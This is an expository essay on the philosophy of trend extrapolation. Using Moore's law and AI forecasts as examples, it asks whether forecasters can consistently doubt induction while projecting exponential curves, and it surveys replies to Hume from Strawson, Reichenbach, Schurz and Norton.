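# Doubting that past trends predict the future while forecasting from an exponential trend

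## The charge, and what "past trends do not predict the future" can mean

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by finding a pattern in its past values (the trend) and extending that pattern beyond the last data point. If the quantity has grown by a constant percentage per period, the trend is exponential and has a constant doubling time. Exponential trends produce striking forecasts because, after several more doublings, the quantity is far larger than any value on record.

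Some forecasters who rely on such a trend also say that the past is a poor guide to the future. They say it to people who expect the coming decades to resemble the last few, and then they hold up a curve fitted to past data. Critics call this self-undermining: if the past does not predict the future, the forecaster's own curve does not predict it either. The charge comes up in disputes over computing, population, climate, technology costs, economic growth and AI. Stripped down, the position under attack has two lines:

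(D) Past trends do not predict the future.

(E) This quantity has doubled every *d* years, so it will reach level *L* by year *t*.

Few people assert both claims in exactly those words, but some come close. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI, sorted people who talk about a "singularity" (a term for various ideas about a coming technological upheaval) into three schools. One, which he called Accelerating Change, holds that our recent past is "not a reliable guide to how much change we should expect". The school's stronger claim is that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so one can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive.

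### What the forecast assumes

If a quantity starts at N0 and doubles every *d* years, its value after *t* years is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

After *d* years the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled; after 2*d* years it has quadrupled. Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides gives

log2 N(t) = log2 N0 + t/d

which is the equation of a straight line. It starts at log2 N0 and climbs one unit every *d* years. This is why forecasters draw exponential trends on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances up the page stand for equal ratios: the curve becomes a line, and anyone with a ruler can extend it.

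A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2 after one year, 1,024 after ten and 1,048,576 after twenty. One that starts at 1 and grows by 1 a year also reaches 2 after one year, but only 11 after ten and 21 after twenty. Percentage growth can also be expressed as a doubling time. A quantity that grows by 7% a year doubles in about ten years, and one that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35.

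The best-known forecast of this form is Gordon Moore's, made when he was director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) looked at the number of components per circuit that minimized the cost per component. That number was then about 50 and had been roughly doubling each year, and Moore concluded that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. Ten doublings of 50 give only 51,200, while ten doublings of 64 give 65,536, so he seems to have read the figure off his chart. EEJournal points out that the chart had just five data points and a vertical axis in powers of two.

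Neither the five data points nor the formula, which works for any *d*, shows that the doubling time will stay the same over the next ten years. Moore saw this and stated the extra assumption openly. He was confident in the rate over the short term. Over the longer term he found it "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason to think that it would not stay nearly constant for at least ten years. Every forecast of form E assumes that the past rate will continue, whether or not the forecaster says so. This is easy to overlook because the forecast values are new and look like a break with the past, even though the ratio between one value and the next is supposed to stay exactly the same.

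Solving the formula for time gives t = d × log2(L/N0), so if the doubling time turns out twice as long, the wait for *L* does too. The level at a fixed date is much more sensitive to the doubling time. Moore's article also has an estimate for 1970, taken from a plot of costs, of about 1,000 components. That is a twentyfold rise in five years, or a doubling every fourteen months, and five more years at the same pace would give 20,000 components in 1975, less than a third of his headline figure. In 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry, Moore told an engineering conference that he now expected a doubling every two years rather than every year. Ten years of growth multiply a quantity by 1,024 at the old rate and by 32 at the new one.

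### Hume's argument

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the most thorough case that nothing entitles anyone to assume the ratio will stay constant. His example in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748) was bread. "Bread that looked like this has nourished me" and "I expect the next loaf that looks like this to nourish me too" are different statements, and Hume asked how a reasoner gets from the first to the second.

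The missing premise would be that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Leah Henderson calls this the Uniformity Principle in *The Problem of Induction*, her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, and presents Hume's argument as a dilemma about how anyone could establish it. Hume allows two kinds of argument.

A demonstrative argument proves its conclusion as a mathematician proves a theorem, so anyone who denies the conclusion contradicts himself. For example, nobody can coherently deny that three times five is half of thirty. But we can coherently suppose that the course of nature will change. Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire, and trees that flourish in December and decay in May. Nobody believes these things, but they involve no contradiction, so no demonstration can rule them out, and therefore none can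 establish the Uniformity Principle.

That leaves arguments from experience, which Hume calls probable. The obvious one is that the future has resembled the past whenever anyone has checked, so it will continue to. But this argument is circular, because it assumes that past checks are a guide to future ones, and whether the past is a guide to the future was the question. Hume writes that if we seriously suspect that the past may be no rule for the future, "all experience becomes useless ...".

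With both kinds of argument ruled out, no chain of reasoning leads from the loaves already eaten to the next one. If an inference without such a chain is unjustified, then so is the expectation about the next loaf. Henderson reports that some recent commentators think Hume never drew this conclusion. He did not live by it. He wrote that as an agent he was quite satisfied, that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, and that he wanted to learn what the inference rests on. Philosophers have since proposed many answers, some of which accept his whole dilemma.

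The same argument applies to E, with years in place of loaves. The quantity has doubled in every year on record, and the forecaster infers that it will double next year. A ten-year forecast requires the same inference ten times. The doubling could stop the day after the last data point without contradiction. Pointing out that the trend has already outlasted several predictions of its end does not answer this doubt. Bertrand Russell explains why in his chapter *On Induction*. We have experience of "past futures", times that once lay ahead and have since gone by, but none of "future futures". The doubter is asking whether future futures will resemble past ones.

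Russell's chapter also contains the famous example of a chicken that a man feeds every day of its life until he wrings its neck. Russell concluded that repetition can never make an expectation certain, so probability is the most we should look for. People often tell the story as if it showed that expectations based on repetition are worthless, but the chicken's expectation of food was right every day except the last. Russell also thought that even a claim of probability rests on a principle of induction, which experience can neither prove nor disprove. A person who says "remember the chicken" may mean this separate point about induction or the earlier one about certainty.

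### Four readings of the doubt

The same looseness affects D. People use the sentence to say at least four things.

The broadest meaning is universal doubt, the claim that no past pattern gives any reason to believe anything about the future. If Hume's argument proves anything against forecasting, it proves this. Such doubt removes the support for an exponential curve, but equally for a flat line and for the expectation that the sun will rise or that bread will nourish us. It also gives no reason to expect change, since a future about which we know nothing might be just like the past. A forecaster who moves from "the past is no guide" to "so prepare for upheaval" has therefore added a claim that the doubt does not support.

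On a statistical reading, D means that forecasts based on trends usually fail. Testing this would require counting how often they have failed. The investment writer Joachim Klement calls extrapolating recent trends the most common mistake that forecasters make in any field, and gives examples from sport, politics and business. This is an experienced observer's opinion, and he offers no count to support it. Even if he is right, it does not follow that forecasts based on trends usually fail, since extrapolation could account for most forecasting errors simply because most forecasts are extrapolations.

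A tally would also need a rule for what counts as failure, which is hard to set for a case like Moore's forecast. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, the ten years after 1965 brought nine doublings where he had projected ten, and the newspaper judged that he "was not off by much". In the museum's account, Moore said in 1975 that the industry had realized his projection. The miss is a tenth of the predicted rise on a logarithmic chart, but it also means that chips had half as many components as he forecast. Both descriptions are accurate, so someone surveying forecasts could count this one as either a success or a failure.

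Someone who distrusts the next trend forecast because earlier ones failed is also projecting a past pattern, the pattern of failures. This is reasonable, but it assumes that past patterns can be evidence about the future, so nobody can use forecasters' bad record to argue that past patterns never are.

Selective doubt is the narrower claim that some past patterns support forecasts, but this particular trend does not, or will not last. Russell's swans illustrate it better than his chicken. A man who has seen a great many white swans and no others can soundly argue from that evidence that all swans are probably white. If he also knows that colour varies a lot within many animal species, he should trust an induction about colour less than one about, say, anatomy. A selective doubter needs additional evidence of this kind to justify trusting this trend less than others.

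Doubters often rely on the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves that start almost exponentially and level off at a ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) concedes that the slogan is true, since no process can grow forever, but objects that it gives no date for the slowdown. The objection seems right, because E only needs the doubling to continue until year *t*. To block the forecast, the doubter has to put the ceiling below *L* or the slowdown before *t*, which requires some model of what drives the trend. The essay demands that people who reject the extrapolation either produce such a model or explain why they depart from the default guess that a process nobody understands will last about as long again as it has lasted already.

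Selective doubt can also point towards faster growth. *What AI can currently do is not the story*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, endorses simple extrapolation in many domains. It finds the method fairly reliable for tasks that AI systems already perform at some minimal level, but much less reliable for tasks they cannot perform at all. It predicts that most of the future economic gains will come from tasks of the second kind, and concludes that a forecaster who only extends existing trends will badly underestimate what is coming.

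On the final, modest reading, a trend is evidence but not a guarantee. Moore's wording fits this reading. So does *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, which says that if a line on a graph has been straight for many years, people often do reasonably well by predicting another year or two of it, though trend lines sometimes change. The short horizon matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each further year of doubling has a 90% chance, independent of the other years. Then the chance of ten in a row is about 35%. The calculation is crude, because real trends more often change gradually than stop suddenly, but it shows how someone can trust a trend for next year and distrust it for the next decade without contradiction.

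The same text raises a difficulty that would remain even if the trend held perfectly. People often want to know what will happen in the world when the quantity reaches a certain level, and extrapolating the trend doesn't answer that. For example, the forecast that machines will be smarter than people when the quantity reaches *L* needs support beyond the forecast that it will reach *L*.

### Three faults

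Critics who call the combination of D and E self-undermining tend to run together three complaints.

One is contradiction. E has three parts: a record that the quantity has doubled every *d* years, a prediction that it will reach *L* by year *t*, and the word "so", which claims that the record supports the prediction. D, even as universal doubt, is compatible with the record and with the prediction on its own, because a quantity can reach a level on schedule whether or not anybody had grounds for expecting it to. But universal doubt does contradict the "so", because it is the view that no past pattern is a reason to believe anything about the future, and E uses a past pattern as such a reason.

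A forecaster could escape the contradiction by deleting the word, but would then face the charge of self-undermining. A position undermines itself when it removes its own support, even if all its claims could be true together. If the trend was the only ground for the prediction, someone who doubts that any past trend predicts the future but keeps the prediction is guessing.

A forecast may also have grounds other than the trend, as Moore's did. The manufacturing tolerances of 1965 already allowed a quarter of a million components per square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. Moore argued that existing optical techniques could achieve this density and that the heat would be manageable. This argument could persuade a reader who distrusts only trend lines, but not one who doubts all inference from the past, because the belief that optical techniques will keep working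 also comes from experience.

Under the statistical reading, how much the doubt weakens the forecast depends on how often such forecasts fail. Suppose seven in ten comparable trend forecasts have failed (an invented figure). A forecaster with no evidence beyond the trend should then give this one about three chances in ten of being right, so "it will reach *L*" is too strong.

The remaining complaint is special pleading, which means holding an opponent to a standard that one doesn't apply to oneself. Scott Alexander's essay *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) opens with a story from the philosopher John Perry about Heraclitus, who taught that nobody can step into the same river twice. If a neighbour claimed an ox that Heraclitus had bought, arguing that it had changed since the purchase and was therefore a different ox, Perry expects that Heraclitus would quickly find a looser notion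 of identity, good enough for settling who owns what. A forecaster does something similar by answering an opponent's trend with "past trends do not predict the future" and then presenting a trend. Pointing out this double standard does not settle which standard should be dropped. Both trends may be good evidence, or neither may be. If there is a relevant difference between them, the forecaster only has to say what it is.

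The table sets the readings against the faults.

| Reading of D | Contradiction | Self-undermining | Special pleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal: no past pattern is evidence | Yes, with the claim that the trend supports the prediction; no, with the bare prediction | Yes, and other grounds drawn from experience go too | If the forecaster exempts one trend, which also means giving up universal doubt |
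| Statistical: trend forecasts usually fail | No | In part: the poor record lowers the odds of this forecast as well | If the forecaster exempts this forecast without a reason |
| Selective: this particular trend will not hold | Only if the doubted trend is the projected one | Only if the projected trend depends on the doubted one | If the forecaster has no reason for trusting one trend and doubting the other |
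| Modest: a trend is evidence but no guarantee | Only if the forecast claims certainty | No | If "no guarantee" counts as a refutation of the opponent's trend alone |

Dependence between trends is easy to miss. Someone can expect chips to keep improving at the old rate while doubting that spending on chip research will keep growing, without contradiction, because these are two different trends. But if the growing spending was what kept the chips improving, doubt about the spending is also a reason to doubt the forecast.

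As Yudkowsky worded it, the school's doubt is about how much change to expect, while its forecast relies on the rate at which change compounds. The doubt is selective, since it allows one feature of the past to carry over and not another, so it does not contradict the forecast. It would be special pleading if the school had no reason for treating the two features differently. The school does offer a reason, which is that technological change feeds on itself and therefore accelerates. To sustain the charge, a critic has to challenge that reason.

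## A forecaster who doubts all induction, and the replies to Hume

Suppose a forecaster doubts all induction and says that no past pattern gives any reason to believe anything about the future. She then shows her audience a quantity that has doubled every year for ten years, and predicts that it will be about a thousand times larger in another ten.

The charge of self-undermining succeeds against her. By her own account, the ten doublings are no reason to expect a thousandfold rise, and neither is anything else she has learned from experience. That includes expert opinion, since she trusts experts because they have been right before.

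Her position looks no better when expressed as probabilities. Suppose she tries to be neutral by treating every possible future as equally likely, and sorts years into those in which the quantity doubles and those in which it doesn't. The probability of ten more doublings is then 1 in 1,024, whether the previous ten years contained ten doublings or none. Henderson describes the general result, from the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning: if all possible sequences of events are equally likely, no method of learning from past data does better on average than random guessing. The forecaster doesn't have to treat all futures as equally likely, and the probability depends on how she sorts the years. With three kinds of year (a fall, a rise short of doubling, and at least a doubling), it drops to 1 in 59,049. But for her record to be evidence of further doublings, she must accept what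 she has denied, that a doubling is more probable after ten doublings than after none.

She also can't apply the doubt only to her opponents. Suppose an opponent expects an economy to keep growing by 2% a year, as it has for decades. His forecast uses the same formula as hers, N0 × 2^(t/d), but with a doubling time of about 35 years instead of one. If it is a mistake to infer future growth from a past growth rate, both of them make it. To exempt her own forecast, she has to name a difference, perhaps that her record is longer or fits its trend line more closely. She is then claiming that records with this feature are better guides than records without it, which she could only have learned from experience with such records. Her selective doubt may be sensible, but she has to argue for it.

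A cleverer forecaster might say that she only borrowed the doubt for the sake of argument. Either past patterns are evidence, and her curve counts, or they aren't, and her opponent has no grounds for expecting a normal future. This argument is consistent, and it is fair against someone who dismisses all trends while assuming that next year will look like this one. But it doesn't produce a forecast. If past patterns aren't evidence, neither side has grounds for a forecast, and if they are, the two sides' trends still have to be weighed against each other, which the doubt doesn't help with.

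### Expecting the opposite

The forecaster could also use counter-induction, which means expecting the opposite of the past pattern. If most observed As have been Bs, a counter-inductivist concludes that it is not true that most As are Bs. Gamblers reason this way about the next spin when they think red is due after a run of black, and so does someone who argues that a long quiet period has to end in upheaval.

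Anyone who had applied the counter-inductive rule to bread, sunrises and seasons would have been wrong nearly every time. But a counter-inductor expects past patterns to reverse, so he concludes from these failures that the rule will start to work. By the rule's own standard, its past failures support it. If it began to work and kept working for years, he would have to expect it to fail and could no longer trust it.

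Counter-induction also gives no definite forecast until somebody chooses a description of the pattern. Suppose a quantity was 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in five successive years. Each value after the first was higher than the one before, so a counter-inductor expects the next one to be 16 or lower. But no value was above 16, so he also expects the next one to be above 16. Both descriptions of the data are true, yet they lead to contradictory forecasts.

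Ordinary induction has the same problem. A person who expects both descriptions to keep holding reaches the same contradiction, except that each description now supports the opposite prediction. Henderson gives the example of someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, but has no reason from that to expect to be under 40 on the next. Nelson Goodman based his "new riddle of induction" on this gap in Hume's account.

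Induction and counter-induction give different predictions once people agree on how to describe the record. If the pattern is doubling and the last value was 16, an inductor expects 32. A counter-inductor expects any value except 32, such as zero, 17 or a billion, so he rules out the only value the exponential forecaster wants to predict. She can use counter-induction to predict growth only if she describes the record as a series of values that never exceeded 16. She can then say that the next value will be higher than 16, but without a growth rate she can't say how high it will be or when the series will reach a given level.

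### Methods that recommend a rival

David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) examines what happens when inductive methods are used to evaluate one another. By an inductive method, Lewis meant a systematic way of letting evidence govern how strongly one believes things. People can use such a method to estimate many quantities, including the accuracy of inductive methods. In Lewis's terms, one method recommends another if, by the first method's estimates, no method is more accurate than the second. A method is immodest if it recommends itself. Self-recommendation seems to be no reason to trust a method, but it is less clear what to conclude when a method recommends a rival. The ranking also changes with the method used to produce it. Lewis compared this to consumer magazines that rank one another, so that a reader has to pick a magazine before learning which one to pick.

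Immodesty alone proves very little. Lewis borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who, when asked whether her crystal ball is reliable, looks into it and sees the answer "Yes". Counter-induction passes the test in the same empty way as long as its record is bad. But a method that fails the test undermines trust in itself. If using a method leads to the estimate that a rival is more accurate, then trusting the method means switching to the rival. Lewis concluded that immodesty is necessary for stable trust but not sufficient.

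This makes the statistical reading of the doubt, that trend forecasts usually fail, stronger than it seemed. Suppose a forecaster who always extends trends does the same with the record of trend forecasts. She finds that in most comparable cases a forecast of no change came closer to the outcome, so by her own method she should expect that to continue. She can refine the method, for example by extending only the kinds of trend that have done well, or switch to forecasting no change, but carrying on as before would mean ignoring her own best estimate.

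Lewis also hoped that the test might settle how cautious an inductive reasoner should be. He applied it to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied, which differ only in a number λ. To predict whether the next item will be of a certain kind, the reasoner adds λ imaginary observations to the real ones, spreads them evenly over the possible kinds, and takes the resulting proportion. With two kinds of year, doubling and other, and *m* doublings in *n* years,

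P(next year is a doubling) = (m + λ/2) / (n + λ)

The larger λ is, the more slowly a reasoner learns from experience. With λ = 2 the formula is Laplace's rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in 1814. After ten doublings in ten years, three choices of λ give these results:

| λ | Next year doubles | All of the next ten years double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
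| 2 | 92% | 52% |
| 10 | 75% | 10% |

A reasoner with λ = 2 and one with λ = 10, using the same data and formula, disagree mildly about next year, but their ten-year forecasts differ by a factor of five.

Lewis proved that exactly one method in the family is immodest if one measures accuracy by Carnap's version of mean squared error. Which one depends on the evidence. If everything in the sample is of one kind, as in a record where every year was a doubling, it is the method with λ = 0. By this test, the forecaster should be certain that the next year will be a doubling, even if her record covers only one year. Lewis thought such certainty plainly unreasonable and preferred to reject the accuracy measure. One possible repair is to disregard how accurate a method would be in circumstances that the evidence has ruled out. Every method in the family is then immodest, so the test can no longer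 be used to choose between them. Either way, the test doesn't show how far a forecaster should trust ten doublings.

Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, drew the stronger conclusion that "no inductive method can coherently recommend a competing inductive method over itself". Suppose a magazine tells its readers to buy only toaster X, but also tells them that the magazine itself is worthless as a guide and that they should follow a rival, which says to buy only toaster Y. Nobody can follow both pieces of advice. Elga then considered a reader who complains that the magazine always ranks itself first among magazines and calls this an ad hoc exception to its usual rigour. The editors can fairly reply that to publish recommendations is to put them forward as good ones, which they can't consistently do while saying that contrary recommendations are better.

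The editors' answer applies only to a whole method. It doesn't allow them to call all toaster ratings worthless, including those from their own laboratory, and then recommend toaster X because of a laboratory test. Nor does it allow an exponential forecaster to exempt only her own curve from her doubts about the past. She might argue that this isn't special pleading because she has to trust her own method, but that method is extending past trends, and her opponent's curve is also an application of it.

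Elga's own target was the view that people should always move towards the opinion of an equally well-informed person who disagrees with them. He argued that this view gives incoherent advice when the disagreement is about the view itself. Littlejohn (2019), in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, replied that a person can suspend judgement about a rule and still follow it. If this is right, a forecaster could coherently suspend judgement about whether extrapolation works and go on extrapolating. That would resemble Hume's explanation that people expect bread to nourish them because of custom or habit, not argument. But if her audience asked why they should believe her forecast, she could only say that she is in the habit of making such forecasts.

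### Induction judged by its own standards

A forecaster who gives up universal doubt still needs an answer to Hume, or at least needs to know how much an answer would justify. Some philosophers think the sceptic's demand is confused. P. F. Strawson argued in 1952 that to ask whether a particular belief about the future is reasonable is to ask whether it meets our ordinary standards, such as whether the person has seen many cases, under varied conditions, with few exceptions. We can answer that question, but he argued that there is no answer to the further question of whether it is reasonable to use those standards at all, because applying them is what "being reasonable" means here. He compared this to the law, where we can look up whether an act is legal, but no law can tell us whether the legal system as a whole is legal.

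On this view, if someone has seen a quantity double ten times out of ten and says this is no reason at all to expect another doubling, they have misunderstood the word "reason". Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point when he asked what such a person would count as grounds, if not past experience.

The American philosopher Laurence BonJour objected that Strawson had changed the subject. Hume wanted to know whether we have any reason to think inductive conclusions are likely to be true, and meeting our standards may have no bearing on that. A community that settled every question by oracle could defend itself the same way, by saying that consulting the oracle is what its members mean by "reasonable". Strawson himself accepted that whether induction will continue to succeed is a separate, factual question. As Henderson points out, if that was Hume's question, showing that induction is rational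 in Strawson's sense doesn't answer it.

Strawson's standards for strong evidence are still useful to a forecaster. Evidence is stronger when there are more favourable cases and when they come from more varied circumstances. Ten yearly doublings that continued through recessions and changes of technology are therefore better evidence than ten in one industry during one boom. The next loaf of bread is much like the earlier ones, but each further year of exponential growth takes the quantity to a level nobody has observed. After ten doublings from 1, the record covers levels up to 1,024, while the forecast for year 20 is above a million. The evidence that the growth rate doesn't depend on the level comes entirely from levels a thousand times lower.

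Max Black, another philosopher of the 1950s, thought that induction could support itself. He argued that inferences from most observed cases to most cases have usually succeeded, so they will usually succeed in future. Hume would have called this circular. Defenders of the argument distinguish two kinds of circularity. A premise-circular argument has its conclusion among its premises. Black's doesn't, since its only premise is about past successes. It is rule-circular, meaning that it uses a rule to show that the same rule is reliable.

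Some philosophers think rule-circularity is harmless. They say that if a rule is reliable, a person who applies it to justified premises reaches a justified conclusion, even if he can't first prove that the rule is reliable. Others point out that deduction can't be justified without circularity either. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts that p, and that p implies q, but refuses to conclude that q. Achilles gets him to accept the extra premise "if p, and p implies q, then q", and the tortoise still refuses. He can keep accepting premises like this without ever using the rule to draw the conclusion.

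Wesley Salmon replied that if rule-circular support is good enough for induction, it is good enough for counter-induction, whose users can argue that their rule will succeed next time because it has a long record of failure. The two arguments have the same structure but favour opposite rules. The British philosopher David Papineau answered that an argument like Black's is a consistency check for people who already rely on induction, and isn't supposed to convert a sceptic or a counter-inductor.

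Checking induction against its own record is somewhat informative, because the result could have been negative. If most inductive inferences had failed, a person using induction would have to conclude that most of them fail. An exponential forecaster can run the same check on her own kind of forecast. The general success of induction won't help her much, because most of that record consists of everyday regularities, such as bread nourishing people and the sun rising. She needs to know how ten-year extrapolations of growth rates have turned out. A poor record there would count against her even if induction has done well overall.

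### Guarantees about the long run

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, accepted Hume's argument and looked for a weaker kind of support for induction. He argued in 1938 that we have a reason to use induction even though we don't know it will work, because if any method can predict the future, induction will. Similarly, a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient still has a reason to operate if he knows that an operation will save the patient if anything can.

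He thought the aim of induction was to find the limiting frequency of some kind of event, which is the value its observed frequency approaches as observations continue without end. Under his method, the straight rule, someone who has seen the event *m* times in *n* observations posits that the limiting frequency is about *m/n*. The world may be too disorderly for a limit to exist, in which case no method will find one. But if a limit exists, the straight rule will find it. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the observed frequency eventually stays as close to the limit as anyone likes, and the observed frequency is what the straight rule uses as its estimate.

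The guarantee puts no bound on how late that point comes. Suppose a quantity doubles every year for 30 years and then never doubles again. After 30 years the straight rule gives a frequency of doubling years of 100%. After 60 years it gives 50%, and after 300 years 10%. The estimate is approaching the true limit of zero, as Reichenbach promised, but in year 30 it was as wrong as it could be. Real quantities can't double every year forever, so the limiting frequency of doubling years is never 100%, which the forecaster knew before she started. She wants to know whether the doublings will last until a particular year, and she can't learn that from a theorem about limits.

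Many other rules come with the same guarantee. One subtracts 10/*n* from the observed frequency and never goes below zero. After ten doublings in ten years it gives 0%, while the straight rule gives 100%. After ten thousand years the two differ by a tenth of a percentage point, and they converge to the same limit. Reichenbach preferred the straight rule because it was simpler to handle and, he claimed, carried the smallest risk. He also compared induction to casting a net in unexplored waters, since a fisherman who doesn't try will certainly catch nothing. The philosopher Marc Lange objected that Reichenbach was assuming the fisherman loses nothing by trying. A company that builds factories for an exponential rise in demand loses a lot of money if the rise doesn't come.

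Reichenbach also considered a soothsayer who really can predict the future. He argued that people would still need induction to infer her ability from her record. Gerhard Schurz developed this argument into a theory of meta-induction, which applies induction to the success of prediction methods instead of to events.

Schurz imagines a game that lasts many rounds. In each round, *m* methods, which can include extrapolation, counter-induction and soothsaying, make predictions. The meta-inductor sees these predictions and announces a weighted average of them. Then the event happens, and each prediction gets a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as bad as possible). A method's weight depends on how far it is ahead of the meta-inductor, and methods that are behind get no weight. By the theorem, the meta-inductor's success rate in the long run equals that of the best available method, whatever the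 events turn out to be. The theorem makes no assumption about the uniformity of nature.

A short-run bound takes a few steps to derive. Let a method's lead be the meta-inductor's total loss so far minus the method's own.

- The meta-inductor weights the methods that are ahead in proportion to their leads.
- Assume that the loss function is convex, so that the loss of an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the separate losses. Then in any round the changes in the leads, weighted by the leads themselves, add up to zero or less.
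- It follows that the sum of the squares of all positive leads rises in each round by at most the sum of the squares of that round's changes. There are *m* changes and none is larger than 1, so the sum rises by at most *m*.
- After *n* rounds the sum is at most *mn*, so no single lead can be larger than √(mn). Dividing by *n* gives the gap per round:

best success rate − meta-inductor's success rate ≤ √(m/n)

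With ten methods and ten yearly rounds, the right-hand side is 1, so the bound rules out nothing. Reducing the gap to 0.1 with ten methods takes 1,000 rounds. A daily weather forecaster reaches that in under three years, but someone who makes one forecast a year needs 1,000 years, and someone who makes ten-year forecasts gets only one new score per decade. Other ways of setting the weights improve the bound to √(ln m / 2n) if the number of rounds is known in advance, but ten methods still need about 115 rounds to reach a gap of 0.1. These are worst cases, and a meta-inductor may do much better in practice.

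Schurz's guarantee requires a finite number of methods and covers only those a person has access to. For any possible future there is some method that predicts it perfectly, so nobody can predict as well as the best of all conceivable methods, and the bound becomes uninformative as *m* grows without limit. Henderson reports a continuing dispute about whether a full answer to Hume would have to cover an infinite or growing pool of methods.

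Schurz moves from meta-induction to ordinary induction by adding that inductive methods have so far predicted much better than their rivals, so a meta-inductor should favour them. He thinks this step isn't circular, because the theorem justifies meta-induction without appeal to experience. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg replied that the theorem justifies only following the meta-inductor. If ordinary induction stopped working tomorrow, the meta-inductor would gradually shift weight to other methods, while a person committed to ordinary induction would not. So the argument gives at most a reason to use ordinary induction for the next prediction. Even that requires ordinary induction to have beaten its rivals by enough that the meta-inductor gives it almost all the weight, which takes more than having done best.

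Sterkenburg's reply matters more for exponential forecasts than for most others. A meta-inductor can reasonably use the method with the best record to predict next year's value. But a ten-year forecast commits the forecaster to that method for all ten years, including years in which a meta-inductor might have dropped it.

### Other curves through the same points

So far we have taken the forecaster's word that the pattern is doubling. But other curves pass through or very near the same points. The five years, numbered 0 to 4, have the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, as before. The logistic curve in the last row is the standard example of a sigmoid.

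| Curve | Fit to the five values | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | Exact | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Doubles until year 12, then stays constant | Exact | 32 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | Exact | 31 | 386 | 6,196 |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | Within 2% | 31 | 506 | 999 |

The forecasts for year 5 are almost the same. For year 20 the highest is about a thousand times the lowest.

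Strawson's standards, as he stated them, don't favour any of these curves over the others. Each has five favourable cases in the same circumstances, because the data are the same. He could add that reasonable people prefer simple patterns, which would count against the curve that stops in year 12. But reasonable people also know that growing things usually level off, which counts in favour of the logistic curve. Black's argument has the same limitation, because it supports projecting observed patterns in general, and every row of the table is an observed pattern. Anyone using the straight rule must choose a kind of event before they can start counting. The polynomial and the doubling curve each matched five years out of five.

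Meta-induction does better because it counts only predictions made before the event. A person who draws a polynomial through all five points afterwards gets no credit. If he had instead extended the simplest polynomial through the points so far each year, he would have predicted 3, 7 and 15, each too low by one. Someone who predicted another doubling each year would have been right all three times, so a meta-inductor has a reason to prefer doubling to the polynomial.

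She has no such reason to prefer endless doubling to doubling that stops in year 12, because the two have made identical predictions so far. The logistic curve has been off by less than 2%, which a small measurement error would hide. If she gives endless doubling and the logistic curve equal weight, her average for year 20 is about 525,000, or about 32,000 if she averages on a logarithmic scale. The theorem gives her no basis for choosing a scale, because it compares methods by their success at predictions whose outcomes are already known, and year 20 hasn't happened yet.

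Formal learning theory may offer a defence of the plain exponential. It studies how quickly a method reaches the truth and how many changes of mind it requires. Some of its results favour starting with the simplest hypothesis and giving it up only when the data force one to. A forecaster who did this would project doubling until it stopped, and would then have to change her mind once. This is a good reason to treat the exponential as a working assumption and check it every year, but not a reason to believe the forecast for year 20, because the method can be wrong at any given date as long as it eventually reaches the truth.

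Adding a rule for choosing the right pattern doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody has to choose that rule too. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes this argument about statistical modelling in general, where somebody has to choose the procedure for deciding whether a model is adequate.

### Local facts

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks philosophers went wrong by searching for a universal rule of induction. On his material theory of induction, facts about the subject matter justify each inductive inference and determine its strength, and no general rule covers them all. In his best-known example, a few samples of the element bismuth that melt at 271°C are good evidence that all bismuth does, but a few samples of wax that melt at 91°C are poor evidence about all wax. Although the two inferences have the same form,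 samples of one chemical element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" covers many different mixtures. In *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, Norton complains that the bare form of a generalization from instances gives no indication of whether the support is weak or strong.

If Norton is right, inductions are justified by a chain of other inductions rather than by the circular argument Hume described. The inference about bismuth depends on a fact about elements. Chemists learned that fact by other inductions, which depended on other facts, and so on, without anyone needing the principle that the future resembles the past. Norton believes that the chain ends harmlessly. His critics doubt this, and some say that an endless regress of justifications does not answer the sceptic. Others doubt that induction can do entirely without general rules. Someone who updates probabilities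 on new evidence, for example, applies the same rule to every subject.

For choosing between curves, the theory is more help than the other four replies. Suppose that the five values are the mass of bacteria in a flask, measured at intervals equal to the time that a cell takes to divide. The biological fact is that every cell divides at about the same rate as long as it has food, so the rate of growth is proportional to the amount already there:

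dN/dt = rN, and therefore N(t) = N0 × e^(rt)

The solution is an exponential with a doubling time of (ln 2)/r. This fact rules out the polynomial, which comparing the five numbers could not do, and identifies the exponential as the right curve while food is plentiful. If the experimenter also knows that the flask holds enough food for 1,000 units, they can use a common model that multiplies the growth rate by the unused share of the capacity, (1 − N/1000). This gives the logistic curve in the table. The experimenter can then predict 31 for the next measurement and 999, rather than a million, for the one in the last column.

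So local facts can single out an exponential, but only if they are the right kind, and they usually also imply a limit to the growth. They must support the growth rate, not just a particular level. Moore observed that existing manufacturing tolerances allowed far denser circuits. This local fact supported his claim that 65,000 components would fit on a chip, but it did not show that the number would double each year until it reached that level.

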